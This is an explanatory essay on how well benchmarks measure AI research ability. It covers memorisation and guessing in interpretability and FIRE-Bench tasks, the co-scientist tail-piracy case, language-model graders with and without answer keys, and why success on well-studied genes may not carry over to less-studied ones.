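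In the printed example, Claude also guesses that the fetching happens in layers 8 to 11. The published heads for that step are in layers 14 to 29, so the guess is roughly right about the function but wrong about the location. It could still help a solver in this test quite a lot, because the test provides the location and scores the function. It would be little help to someone who had to find the heads first.

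A model can guess the conclusion of a paper published after its training if a well-read person would expect that conclusion, so using only newer papers doesn't prevent guessing. Haklay and colleagues think the risk is especially high for circuits, because researchers have studied only a few simple behaviours and there are few plausible explanations. One remedy is to use planted answers, which are facts that the test's builders put into the material. An easier check is to run the whole test without the evidence and see how much of the score remains.

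### Scrambling the evidence

The researchers did something close to that for the circuit that Claude remembered. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The system sees the true result when α is 0 and the right numbers attached to the wrong words when α is 1. If Claude had been reciting the published circuit, the noise would have made little difference.

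Both systems' scores dropped substantially once α went above 0.7, so memory can't explain all of their performance. Below that level the scores hardly changed, even with half of each result replaced by noise. Haklay and colleagues suggest that Claude may have fallen back on memory or seen the real pattern through the noise.

The second explanation is more plausible than it sounds. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on Mary. With α at 0.7, Mary still receives at least 24%, while a random word receives about 56%. In a single sentence, the head appears to attend to the wrong word. But if the shuffling differs between sentences, the wrong word changes while the recipient's name always gets a noticeable share, and a system comparing ten sentences could detect that.

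The drop at high noise is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it first appears. The agent was told to base its conclusions only on experimental results, and it seems to have done so when the results contradicted what Claude remembered. But memory may still have played a part when the results matched it, as they usually would in the ordinary test. The researchers also ran the noise test only on this circuit, so it can't show how much guessing contributed to the other scores.

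### When the experts may be wrong

Some disagreements between the agent and the answer key turned out to come from doubtful labels in the key. For example, the published label for one head in Pythia-160M was "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers then checked the head on 150 passages from a large text collection, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

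That figure doesn't prove the label is wrong, because the original study was about one kind of sentence and a head may behave differently in ordinary text. The boxes task provides stronger evidence, since the researchers checked the published labels on examples from the task itself. The original paper on that task describes 40 heads as fetching the correct object. In a test on 500 examples, 28 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time. Five usually favoured a wrong object.

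A solver that described those heads accurately could lose marks. Since this group contains 40 of the task's 64 components, its label has a large effect on the score. A model that had memorised the paper would avoid losing those marks by repeating the published label.

### Scoring groups without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't depend on what experts concluded. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model's behaviour. The researchers swap two parts of each pair of heads separately. One part, called KQ, determines which words a head attends to, and the other, OV, determines what it copies from them. After each swap they measure how far the probabilities of the possible next words have moved. The distance between two heads is the average for the two swaps:

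distance = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move apart.

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. The standard way to measure this is the silhouette score. If *a* is a head's average distance from the rest of its group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) divided by whichever of the two is larger. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive score means that the head fits better in its own group. The table gives averages for five of the tasks:

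| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems clearly beat random grouping but mostly score well below the experts. The agent still has no consistent advantage over the single pass on this measure, so the experiments don't seem to have improved its grouping either.

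The swap score can help researchers choose among repeated runs on a circuit that nobody has explained yet. On four of the five tasks, runs with a higher swap score tended to agree more with the experts. On Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

It doesn't solve the larger problem, as Haklay and colleagues accept. The score depends only on how the system groups components, so a system could form the right groups and describe them all wrongly. A model that had memorized the published groups would also still score well.

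### FIRE-Bench

Haklay and colleagues' agent starts with the circuit already found. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent much less. Its main benchmark has 30 tasks, each from a paper on language model behaviour that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024 or 2025. The agent receives the research question, the datasets to use and the criteria for measuring results, but not the original method or findings. It has to design the experiments, write and run the code, and draw its own conclusions.

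One task asks how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is a U-shape, with accuracy highest when the information is at the start or the end. A grading model breaks the agent's conclusion into separate claims and compares them with the claims in the paper. The final score, F₁, combines precision (the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports) and recall (the share of the paper's claims that the agent found). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), expressed here out of 100.

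The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7, and the other three averaged between 31.9 and 41.9. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do. They are more useful as evidence about this kind of test.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of memory by comparing papers published before and after each model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Because some tasks are harder than others, they split the results by difficulty. The number of tasks is in brackets:

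| Model and difficulty | Published before the cutoff | Published after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini, medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini, hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5, easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5, medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5, hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

If memory were inflating the scores, they should be higher for the older papers at every level of difficulty, and they aren't. Wang and colleagues find no strong sign of contamination, but note that the comparison is too coarse to rule it out.

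That caution is necessary, particularly for GPT-5. If the older and newer papers had each matched the benchmark's overall mix of difficulty, o4-mini would have averaged about 33 on both, while GPT-5 would have averaged about 41 on the older papers and 35 on the newer ones. Almost all of GPT-5's gap comes from 13 medium-difficulty tasks whose scores vary widely, so it may be chance. But a test this small could easily miss an inflation of five or ten points.

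The comparison also can't detect guessing, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. A model that knows people remember the beginning and end of a list best might guess the U-shape. The question makes this easier by naming position as the thing to vary. The original researchers had to think of that themselves, but a question written backwards from a finding tends to point towards it. One agent scored 91.7 on this task. Because the experiment is simple, the score may reflect good research, but it can't be used to distinguish research from recall or guessing.

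Failures are easier to interpret than successes, because memory and guessing would both normally raise the score. In one task, on racial bias in medical predictions, the original researchers removed every sign of race from patients' notes, then added back a single label so that nothing else differed. All the agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Two of them scored zero in every run, which would be surprising if they had known the published conclusion.

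Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agents were losing marks for valid discoveries that the papers had missed. Only 4.5% to 10.9% of the unsupported claims were plausible alternatives. Between 42% and 71% contradicted the paper, depending on the agent. The researchers treat these contradictions as errors, and most probably are, although Haklay and colleagues' results show that the paper isn't always right.

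### Google's AI co-scientist and the stolen tails

The most famous test of this type used a single question whose answer was unpublished at the time. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, of Imperial College London, study how genes move between bacteria. Some genes travel in viruses called phages. A phage has a head that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and the tail determines which species the phage can enter.

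The Imperial team studied stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which make their own small heads but no tails. Without a tail they shouldn't be able to enter a new cell, yet they turn up in many different species. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) eventually published the explanation, which they call "tail piracy". The heads attach to tails from the phages of unrelated species, and those tails let them into new hosts.

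The team missed this for years because they kept misreading data they already had. In an interview for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés blames an assumption he shared with others in the field, that whatever leaves an infected cell is a complete particle with its tail already attached. In fact, heads without tails were leaving the cell and picking up loose tails outside it.

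Google then offered the Imperial researchers access to its AI co-scientist, a group of language models that propose and rank hypotheses. Levey reports in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the researchers realised checking a new hypothesis could take years, so they asked a question whose answer they already knew. Two days later the system returned several suggestions. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top-ranked one matched the unpublished result. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had had access to his work. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Google said it hadn't.

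The team had kept the finding secret while it applied for a patent, and there is no evidence that the system saw the manuscript. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the models had only the research question, the introduction and the list of references, and that the system "could have known nothing" of how these elements use other viruses' tails. But Google's own paper, *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), describes the input as a one-page brief and two papers. One of those was the Imperial group's 2023 paper on cf-PICIs, whose title includes the words "steals bacteriophage tails".

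The unpublished part was smaller than many accounts suggest. The 2023 paper had already given part of the answer by reporting that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and biologists had known for decades that the tail determines the host. The remaining step was to infer that an element found in many hosts must be using many kinds of tail.

Specialists with the same facts had missed that step for years, though it looks easy in hindsight. Penadés also says that the team gave other AI systems the same input and that none came close to finding it. If the paper had revealed the answer, at least one of them should probably have found it. The co-scientist also identified two proteins, the adapter and the connector, that the team already knew were important for joining heads to tails.

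The system's answer still left out much of the discovery, including how or when the heads and tails meet, which had confused the researchers. When Penadés asked a follow-up question about how the particles form, he thought the reply was "crap". He believes the system succeeded by connecting published facts without the assumption that had misled his team. That would make it useful to researchers, but it might have avoided the mistake because it had less information about how phages normally behave.

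Opinions of the result differ. Penadés told Levey that the system had proposed "the very same hypothesis" that his team reached through years of work. The paper he wrote with Google describes AI as a "creative engine" for science, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* says the idea would have saved his team years. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information in this way. She told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper".

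At most, the case shows that the system can combine published findings into a correct hypothesis that experts had overlooked. It can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Penadés calls the case "the perfect system to test", because all the pieces were already in the literature. People who knew the answer also chose the question and the background papers, and even careful people may include more relevant material than they would have before they knew it. Nobody has suggested that they did so deliberately.

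Google DeepMind (2026) has since begun offering the system to individual researchers, who will mostly ask it questions that nobody has answered. Before the test on tails, Costa had asked the co-scientist one such question, which biologists had failed to answer for 70 years. He asked how bacteria begin conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA from one cell to another. It gave him five hypotheses, which impressed him, but testing even the highest-ranked one would have taken many months.

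## Graders that are given the reference answer

Penadés could tell that the co-scientist's top hypothesis about phage tails was right as soon as he read it, because his team had already found the answer. Costa didn't have the answer to the question about conjugation, so he couldn't judge the system's five hypotheses that way.

A grader needs the key to judge whether the solver found the answer. Without it, the grader has to solve the problem itself. If it gets the problem wrong, it will reject correct responses and accept incorrect ones, and the solver's score will partly reflect the grader's mistakes.

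A short program can check an answer against the key when the answer is a letter or a single number, but ordinary prose is harder to check. If the key is 21.3%, a solver might write "just over 21 per cent, in a 2019 paper", which a program looking for an exact match would reject. Testers therefore often use a language model as the grader. They give it a prompt containing the question, the key, the solver's response and a rule for how close the response must be to the key, and ask it to mark the response correct or incorrect. GPT-5 did a version of this in the circuit study, where it matched explanations to a closed list.

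### Solar-cell answers graded with and without the key

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much difference the answer key makes. They used templates to write 755 questions about 45,441 records of experimental perovskite solar cells, so that a database query could compute every answer. These cells use a family of crystalline materials instead of silicon. Some questions ask for one number from one paper. Others ask how many papers meet a condition, what the median efficiency of a group of devices is, or how a measurement changed over several years.

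Six systems answered every question, which produced 4,530 responses. All six used the same small model, Qwen3-14B. One answered from memory, four searched the text of papers, and one could also query the database. Only 20.4% of the responses were correct.

Three graders then judged all the responses under three conditions. In the first, they had the key and the permitted margin of error. In the second, they had no key but could read what the system had retrieved, which was up to eight passages and, for the database system, its queries and their results. In the third, they had only the question and the response.

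| Grader | What it had | Agreement with the truth | Kappa | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Accuracy it reported (true figure 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 99.4% | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and response | 84.9% | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
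| Qwen3-14B | Key | 88.4% | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and response | 55.2% | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 85.0% | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 70.5% | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and response | 49.2% | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

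Claude's 84.9% agreement in the third condition sounds respectable, but a grader that rejected every response unread would have scored 79.6%, because that is the share of responses that were wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement that chance would produce, then

kappa = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *E* is the agreement expected if Claude had accepted the same share of responses, 23.0%, but picked them at random. It would have correctly accepted 0.204 × 0.230 of the responses and correctly rejected 0.796 × 0.770, for a total of 0.66. Kappa is therefore (0.849 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.56. The same calculation for Claude with the key gives about 0.98.

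Qwen3-8B with the key had a higher kappa than Claude Opus 5.5 without it (0.621 against 0.557), although Claude is a far stronger model. But the key doesn't make a weak grader reliable, since even with the correct number in the prompt, Qwen3-14B accepted one wrong response in ten and rejected one correct response in six.

The retrieved passages hardly helped Claude. The eight passages total about 2,400 words, which is too little to check a median across hundreds of papers. Claude struggled even with questions about a single paper, where it accepted 35% of the wrong responses without the passages and 30% with them. A paper on solar cells usually reports results for several devices, including some made only for comparison, so a response can quote a real figure from the right paper but for the wrong device.

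### Errors that cancel out

When Claude had the retrieved material, it reported an overall accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. But the rates in the table imply that it rejected about 310 of the 924 correct responses and accepted about 320 of the 3,606 wrong ones. These more than 600 wrong verdicts barely changed the overall figure because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

Someone who checked only this grader's total against a known total would have approved it. But whether its errors balance depends on how many of the responses are correct. With the same two error rates, the grader would report about 55% for a solver that was right 80% of the time.

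Errors can also change which system appears to be best. The system that answered from memory was the worst of the six, with a true accuracy of 4.2%. Both Qwen graders ranked it first when they had only the question and the response, because Qwen3-14B accepted 68% of its wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91%. The rank correlations in Han, Zhou and Yuan imply that the two graders put only 8 and 9 of the 15 pairs of systems in the right order. Qwen3-14B had also written the answers it was grading, so it may have accepted them because they came from its own memory. Qwen3-8B belongs to the same family and may have learned some of the same falsehoods.

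Claude made its worst grading mistakes on the best system, the one that could query the database. Without the key, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text, so it estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4% when it was actually 52.6%. A statistic from a wrong query can look just as precise as one from a correct query. When Claude could read the queries, it caught some faults, such as a mean where the question asked for a median, but it still accepted 26% of the wrong answers. Even so, it ranked the six systems fairly well, putting 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order without the key and all 15 with it.

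### Judging work that has no key

Claude's kappa of 0.982 mostly measures whether it can find a claim in a short piece of text and compare it with a number. Most benchmarks need only this skill from a grader, but the score is weak evidence of whether Claude can judge solar-cell research. On questions about trends and comparisons between materials, Claude's kappa was about 0.9 with the answer key and below 0.1 without it. The lower figures are the relevant ones for questions that nobody has answered, because those have no key.

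*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research, where the better proposal can't be computed from a database. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, and the researchers who gave those scores felt strongly confident in them. The model being tested reads both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

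The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. They calculated this by taking each proposal's score from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the original scorers. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Nearly all the other models scored closer to 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

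The comparison with humans has some weaknesses. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little working and couldn't search the web. The models also had no discussion stage. A larger problem is that the labels are opinions, so a model that saw a real weakness in a proposal the researchers liked would lose the mark.

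*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) avoided relying on opinion by using planted flaws. The researchers reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological fault added. To get a pair right, a model has to pick the sounder version in both reading orders. Claude Opus 5, which scored near chance on TASTE, got 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs right. Some of its misses are probably due to invalid pairs, because a human check of a sample suggests that only about 86% are valid. The models tended to prefer a flawed design when it looked more specific, transparent or conventional, which resembles Claude's trouble with precise but wrong statistics about solar cells.

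Another alternative is to test a model's research judgement by running the experiments it proposes. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model receives a research problem and designs a series of experiments, and a separate coding agent runs each one and reports the results. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that current models have no research judgement, but TasteVal is easier than TASTE in one important way. A model that chooses a bad experiment in TasteVal sees the result and can try something else, whereas in TASTE it must judge written proposals without seeing any results. Experts' preferences between proposals may also be a poor guide to which research would succeed. None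 of these tests can settle that, because nobody has carried out the proposals in TASTE.

### When the key is wrong or too narrow

The main objection to giving graders a key is that they may enforce its mistakes. A solver that correctly described the doubtful heads in the circuit study could lose marks. The solar-cell answers have a similar problem, even though a computer calculated them. In an audit of the device records, Han, Zhou and Yuan found 13 with suspiciously high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers on cells for indoor or dim light. Efficiencies measured in dim light aren't comparable with those in standard sunlight. Six of the 755 answers depend on these records, so a solver that excluded those records for good reason could be marked wrong. Removing the six questions changes kappa by at most 0.005, but the audit covered only one kind of error.

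A key can also be accurate but too narrow. A question might ask for the highest solar cell efficiency in a given year without saying whether to count tandem cells, which stack two or more light-absorbing layers. One solver could reasonably include them and another leave them out. The key contains only one of the two numbers, so a grader that follows it strictly will reject the other.

Experiments with false references show that some graders follow them. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that check the values an AI agent fills in when it uses a tool, such as a hire car's identification number. The researchers hid the text that contained the correct value and left a wrong value of the same kind in view. All four graders then scored the correct value above the wrong one only 27% to 40% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the correct source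 was in view, they scored correct values above wrong ones at least 92% of the time.

In another test, the researchers took 59 wrong values and showed the graders passages from earlier in the task that happened to contain them. Three of the graders each accepted between 28 and 49 of the values. The largest grader, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only 2, so a stronger grader may be harder to mislead in this way. The study didn't test any larger models, so the leading models may not behave like the other three.

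In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite failure. They replaced the answers to factual questions with false ones and told 13 graders to mark responses against the new key. For a question about a goalkeeper, the answer "Gianluigi Buffon" might become "Jens Lehmann", or the name of someone who never played football. A grader that followed its instructions would accept a response that matched the false key, but many rejected it because it conflicted with what they had learned in training. On SciQ, a science question set, GPT-4o applied the original key correctly 98.5% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 49.8% with randomly chosen false answers and 77.1% with plausible ones. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by almost 60 percentage points with the random answers.

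Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't solve the problem. That seems right for parameter count, but their own table shows that newer models and models that reason before answering do much better. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. Qwen3-30B lost up to 49 points, while its reasoning version lost at most 14. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when grading, and suggests that stronger models might be worse. The GPT-5 result suggests the opposite, and it is more direct evidence because it comes from a grading test.

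The two failures are compatible. A grader can't have learned a hire car's identification number in training, so it has no memory to contradict the number it is given. But it has learned who Buffon is, so its memory can conflict with the key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that graders were most likely to override the key on facts that never change, and least likely on facts that change quickly, about which a model's memory is less certain. When they used a false answer that the grader believed, the problem almost disappeared.

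This suggests that a grader's own knowledge will give little protection against a wrong key in a less-studied case, because the grader must know a subject well to notice the mistake and is least likely to know subjects on which little has been published. A tester could ask the grader for two verdicts, one on whether the response matches the key and the other on whether the key looks right. The first would determine the score, and a human expert could review the items where the two conflict. That should catch some errors in well-known subjects, but the expert will also need to check a sample of the other items.

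A grader can also use a key that another model wrote. In the test with the hidden value, Ma and colleagues had a separate model read the full task history and write down the value it expected, along with its source. Given that reference, all four graders scored correct values above wrong ones more than 98% of the time. The separate model never saw the value under review, so it couldn't look for reasons to agree with it. This works only if the answer is somewhere in the material, so it wouldn't produce a key for Costa's question about conjugation.

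### Other legitimate uses of a key

Testers sometimes have good reasons to show part of the answer key to the solver as well. The resulting score is aided, and it is misleading only if someone reports it as unaided.

One reason to give a system correct information is to test a single stage of a longer process. If a solar-cell system gives the wrong median, it may have found the wrong papers or miscalculated from the right ones. Giving it the correct records tests the calculation alone. The score's label should include what the testers supplied, such as "accuracy at calculating medians, with the correct records supplied". Fort stated that he had isolated the code in his first test of the FreeBSD flaw, but others left that out when they repeated the result.

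The same kind of test can give an upper limit. If a system calculates only 60% of medians correctly from the right records, better searching alone is unlikely to raise its score much above 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all 16 runs in Semgrep's test when it had only the faulty functions, so help finding the location wouldn't have been enough. The limit applies only to the model and prompt tested, and it assumes the supplied information is complete and doesn't confuse the model. A label such as "upper limit, with the correct file supplied" would make this clear, preferably with the unaided score beside it.

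Keys are also useful in training. In a common method, the model attempts a question, a grader compares the response with the key, and training makes matching responses more likely. The key never appears in the model's prompt, but the model may memorise the answer over many attempts, so developers should label those questions as training data and leave them out of later tests. Other methods put the key in the prompt, have the model write a solution, and then train the model on that solution. Developers should label these solutions as written with the answer in view, since they can be much worse training material than solutions written without it. In either case, published scores should come from new questions that the trained model answers without the key. Wrong keys probably do more harm in training than in testing, because the model learns to give the wrong answer as well as losing a mark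 for the right one.

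## What success on well-studied cases shows about less-studied ones

To get from a score on solved cases to trust in a model's answers about unsolved ones, people rely on an argument that they seldom write down:

1. The system agrees with experts on cases that experts have settled.
2. It does so by reasoning from the evidence.
3. The same reasoning works on cases that nobody has settled.
4. So its conclusions about those cases deserve trust as well.

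The *transfer argument* infers from a model's success on well-studied cases that it will also succeed on less-studied ones. Some version of this argument must be acceptable, because people trust human experts on the same basis. Medical students learn from solved cases and are tested on them, then treat patients whose illness nobody has diagnosed yet. But they take those exams without the answer key, and most of their patients turn out to have a disease that the textbooks describe.

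A benchmark score is direct evidence only that the system agrees with experts. If the answer was in the prompt, the system may still have reasoned its way to it, but the score gives almost no reason to think so, or to expect similar success on less-studied cases.

Even with no leak, reasoning that worked on solved cases may not work on new ones, because it can depend on something that only well-studied cases have. Suppose a model settles some cases by a shortcut, such as picking the best-known candidate, and works out the rest from the evidence. The shortcut is legitimate and may be sensible, but it affects the score the same way a leak does, so the same formula applies. If the model scores 80% overall and the shortcut is right 95% of the time, the model could be getting 65% of the remaining cases right (if the shortcut settles half of all cases) or only 35% (if it settles three-quarters).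 For new cases where the shortcut doesn't help, 65% or 35% is a better forecast than 80%, assuming those cases are no harder.

### What a less-studied case takes away

The most obvious difference is that a less-studied case has no key for a prompt to contain or a search agent to find.

The training data also contains less about less-studied cases. On a famous question, a model's answer can mix material from its training data with conclusions drawn from the evidence, as Claude's may have done with the Mary-and-John circuit. When the training data contains almost nothing about the subject, the model has only the evidence and any general knowledge that applies.

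On a solved case, the tester has usually narrowed the search too, often without meaning to, because knowing which function is faulty or which variable mattered affects how they write the question. This happened in some of the FIRE-Bench tasks. An unsolved case comes without that help and has more possible answers, because there is no closed list of published explanations to choose from, so a lucky guess is much less likely.

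Less-studied genes may also lack informative names. A model that has never read a paper about the insulin receptor gene can work out a good deal about it from its name. Many less-studied genes have only a provisional label, the letters LOC followed by a number, which gives no clue to what they do.

### Genes with few publications

Genetics is a useful place to look for these effects because researchers have studied some human genes for decades and others hardly at all. For *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) used public databases to write more than 540,000 questions about over 190,000 human genes. They tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710 questions. For multiple-choice questions, they moved the correct option through every position so that a model couldn't gain by favoring one position.

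Huang and colleagues then compared genes that have standard names with LOC genes, which typically have few publications. Models were substantially more accurate on the better-studied genes in all three tasks compared. They show the gap only in a chart, so its exact size is hard to state.

They suggest two causes. Well-studied genes appear more often in the training data, and their names often carry clues. The comparison can't separate these causes, because LOC genes have both fewer papers and less informative names. Other results suggest that wording matters a lot. The best model scored about 90% on questions about a gene's other names, which a model can often guess from the spelling, but the best score on questions about which chromosome a gene is on was 56%.

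Missing knowledge does not seem to be the whole problem. When Huang and colleagues added abstracts of papers about a gene to questions about its function, answers did not consistently improve. With the abstracts, models that had to name functions in biologists' standard vocabulary produced fewer valid terms and more unsupported ones. Part of that drop probably comes from the scoring, which favours the wording of the databases over true details from the abstracts.

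Some questions had no recorded answer, so the correct response was "no right answer". Models working on less-studied cases very often need to recognize when there is no recorded answer. Larger and newer models were generally better at this, which is encouraging, but most models did it less often for chromosomes than for names.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current models may well do better. The study also mainly tests recall. Even its obscure genes have database entries, which the researchers needed to mark the answers. The study is good evidence that models know less about less-studied genes, but it doesn't show that they reason worse about them.

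### Ranking the best-known genes first

A doctor treating a patient with a rare genetic disease may have dozens of suspect genes and need to know which to examine first. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (Neeley, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the GPT-4 generation on this task, using 1,353 patients whose disease-causing gene was already known. Each model received a patient's symptoms and a list of 5, 25 or 50 genes, and ranked the genes. GPT-4 did best, putting the right gene first about 30% of the time.

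The models also tended to rank a gene higher if it was better known, as measured by its number of submissions to ClinVar. Laboratories use this public database to share genetic variants and what they know about their effects. The models also tended to rank a gene lower if it came late in the list, although list position has nothing to do with biology.

Some preference for well-documented genes is reasonable, since those genes cause many of the diseases that doctors diagnose. But a test made of solved cases exaggerates how useful this preference is. Doctors often solved those cases because somebody had already linked the gene to a disease. An undiagnosed patient may have a fault in a gene that nobody has linked to a disease, and then the same preference pushes the right answer down the list.

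The results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. The models did worst on patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people still undiagnosed after earlier testing. In a sample of 270 cases, Neeley and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether any gene on the list was directly linked to the symptoms. GPT-4 put the right gene first in more than 30% of the cases where it reported a direct link, and in 20% of the others. The harder cases may differ in other ways, for instance in how vaguely the doctors described the symptoms.

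Each list was itself a partial answer because it always included the causal gene. Neeley and colleagues built the lists by adding that gene to a random selection of the patient's other candidates. Random guessing would rank it first 20% of the time on a list of five and 2% of the time on a list of 50. For an undiagnosed patient, the list may not include the causal gene.

Neeley and colleagues got better results from GPT-3.5 by splitting the genes into random groups of five, having the model rate each group, and averaging over many groupings. They say this reduces both the effect of list order and the model's preference for famous genes. Shuffling should help with list order, but it is less clear why it would reduce the preference for famous genes, since they are just as famous in a group of five.

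### The same gene under different treatments

In another genetics study, a system did almost perfectly on new cases for a reason that wouldn't carry over to new genes. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, studied programs that predict whether a treatment will change a particular gene's activity in a particular type of cell. The treatment can be a drug or the suppression of another gene. Laboratories can measure this directly, but there are far too many combinations to measure them all.

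The researchers scored predictions by AUROC, the chance that a program gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case where the gene responded than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They calculated AUROC over all the cases together, and also for each gene separately, averaging the results. The per-gene average measures how well the program can tell which treatments affect a particular gene.

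| Cells and treatments | Method | AUROC, all cases together | AUROC, one gene at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, drugs | STATE (not a language model) | 0.992 | 0.492 |
| Melanoma, drugs | PerturbDiff (not a language model) | 0.987 | 0.511 |
| Melanoma, drugs | GPT-5.4 mini, ordinary prompt | 0.666 | 0.492 |
| Melanoma, drugs | GPT-5.4 mini, with comparison cases | 0.980 | 0.556 |
| Leukaemia, suppressed genes | Qwen3.5 9B, ordinary prompt | 0.511 | 0.485 |
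| Leukaemia, suppressed genes | Qwen3.5 9B, with comparison cases | 0.816 | 0.607 |

STATE and PerturbDiff seem almost perfect when the gene varies between comparisons, but they do no better than guessing when it stays the same. Some genes respond to nearly everything and others to hardly anything. If one gene responds to 90% of drugs and another to 5%, a program that ignores the drug and always predicts a response for the first gene and none for the second will be right 92.5% of the time on average.

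This can happen without a leak. The 265 treatments in the melanoma test were not among the examples available to the programs, but the shortcut still worked because it depends on a record of how each gene has behaved before. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare well-studied genes with less-studied ones, but a gene that nobody has measured has no such record, so the high overall score gives little reason to expect good predictions about it.

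Another problem was that the language models could nearly always produce a reason to expect a response. With the ordinary prompt, Mistral-7B predicted a response in 92.1% of the cases it answered, when the true rate was 29.0%. Yuan and colleagues argue that when a prompt asks for a biological mechanism, the model produces a plausible one and uses it as evidence. On an unsolved case, a reader would have only that plausible mechanism by which to judge the prediction.

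The researchers' remedy, labelled "comparison cases" in the table, was to show the model how the same gene responded to related treatments, including the ones that had no effect. This helped, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the evidence itself. A simple weighted vote over such cases, with no language model, scored 0.574 per gene on the melanoma data and 0.711 on the leukaemia data, higher than both language models in the table. However, these are small models, and a leading model might make better use of the same evidence.

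### AI agents that improve other models' behaviour

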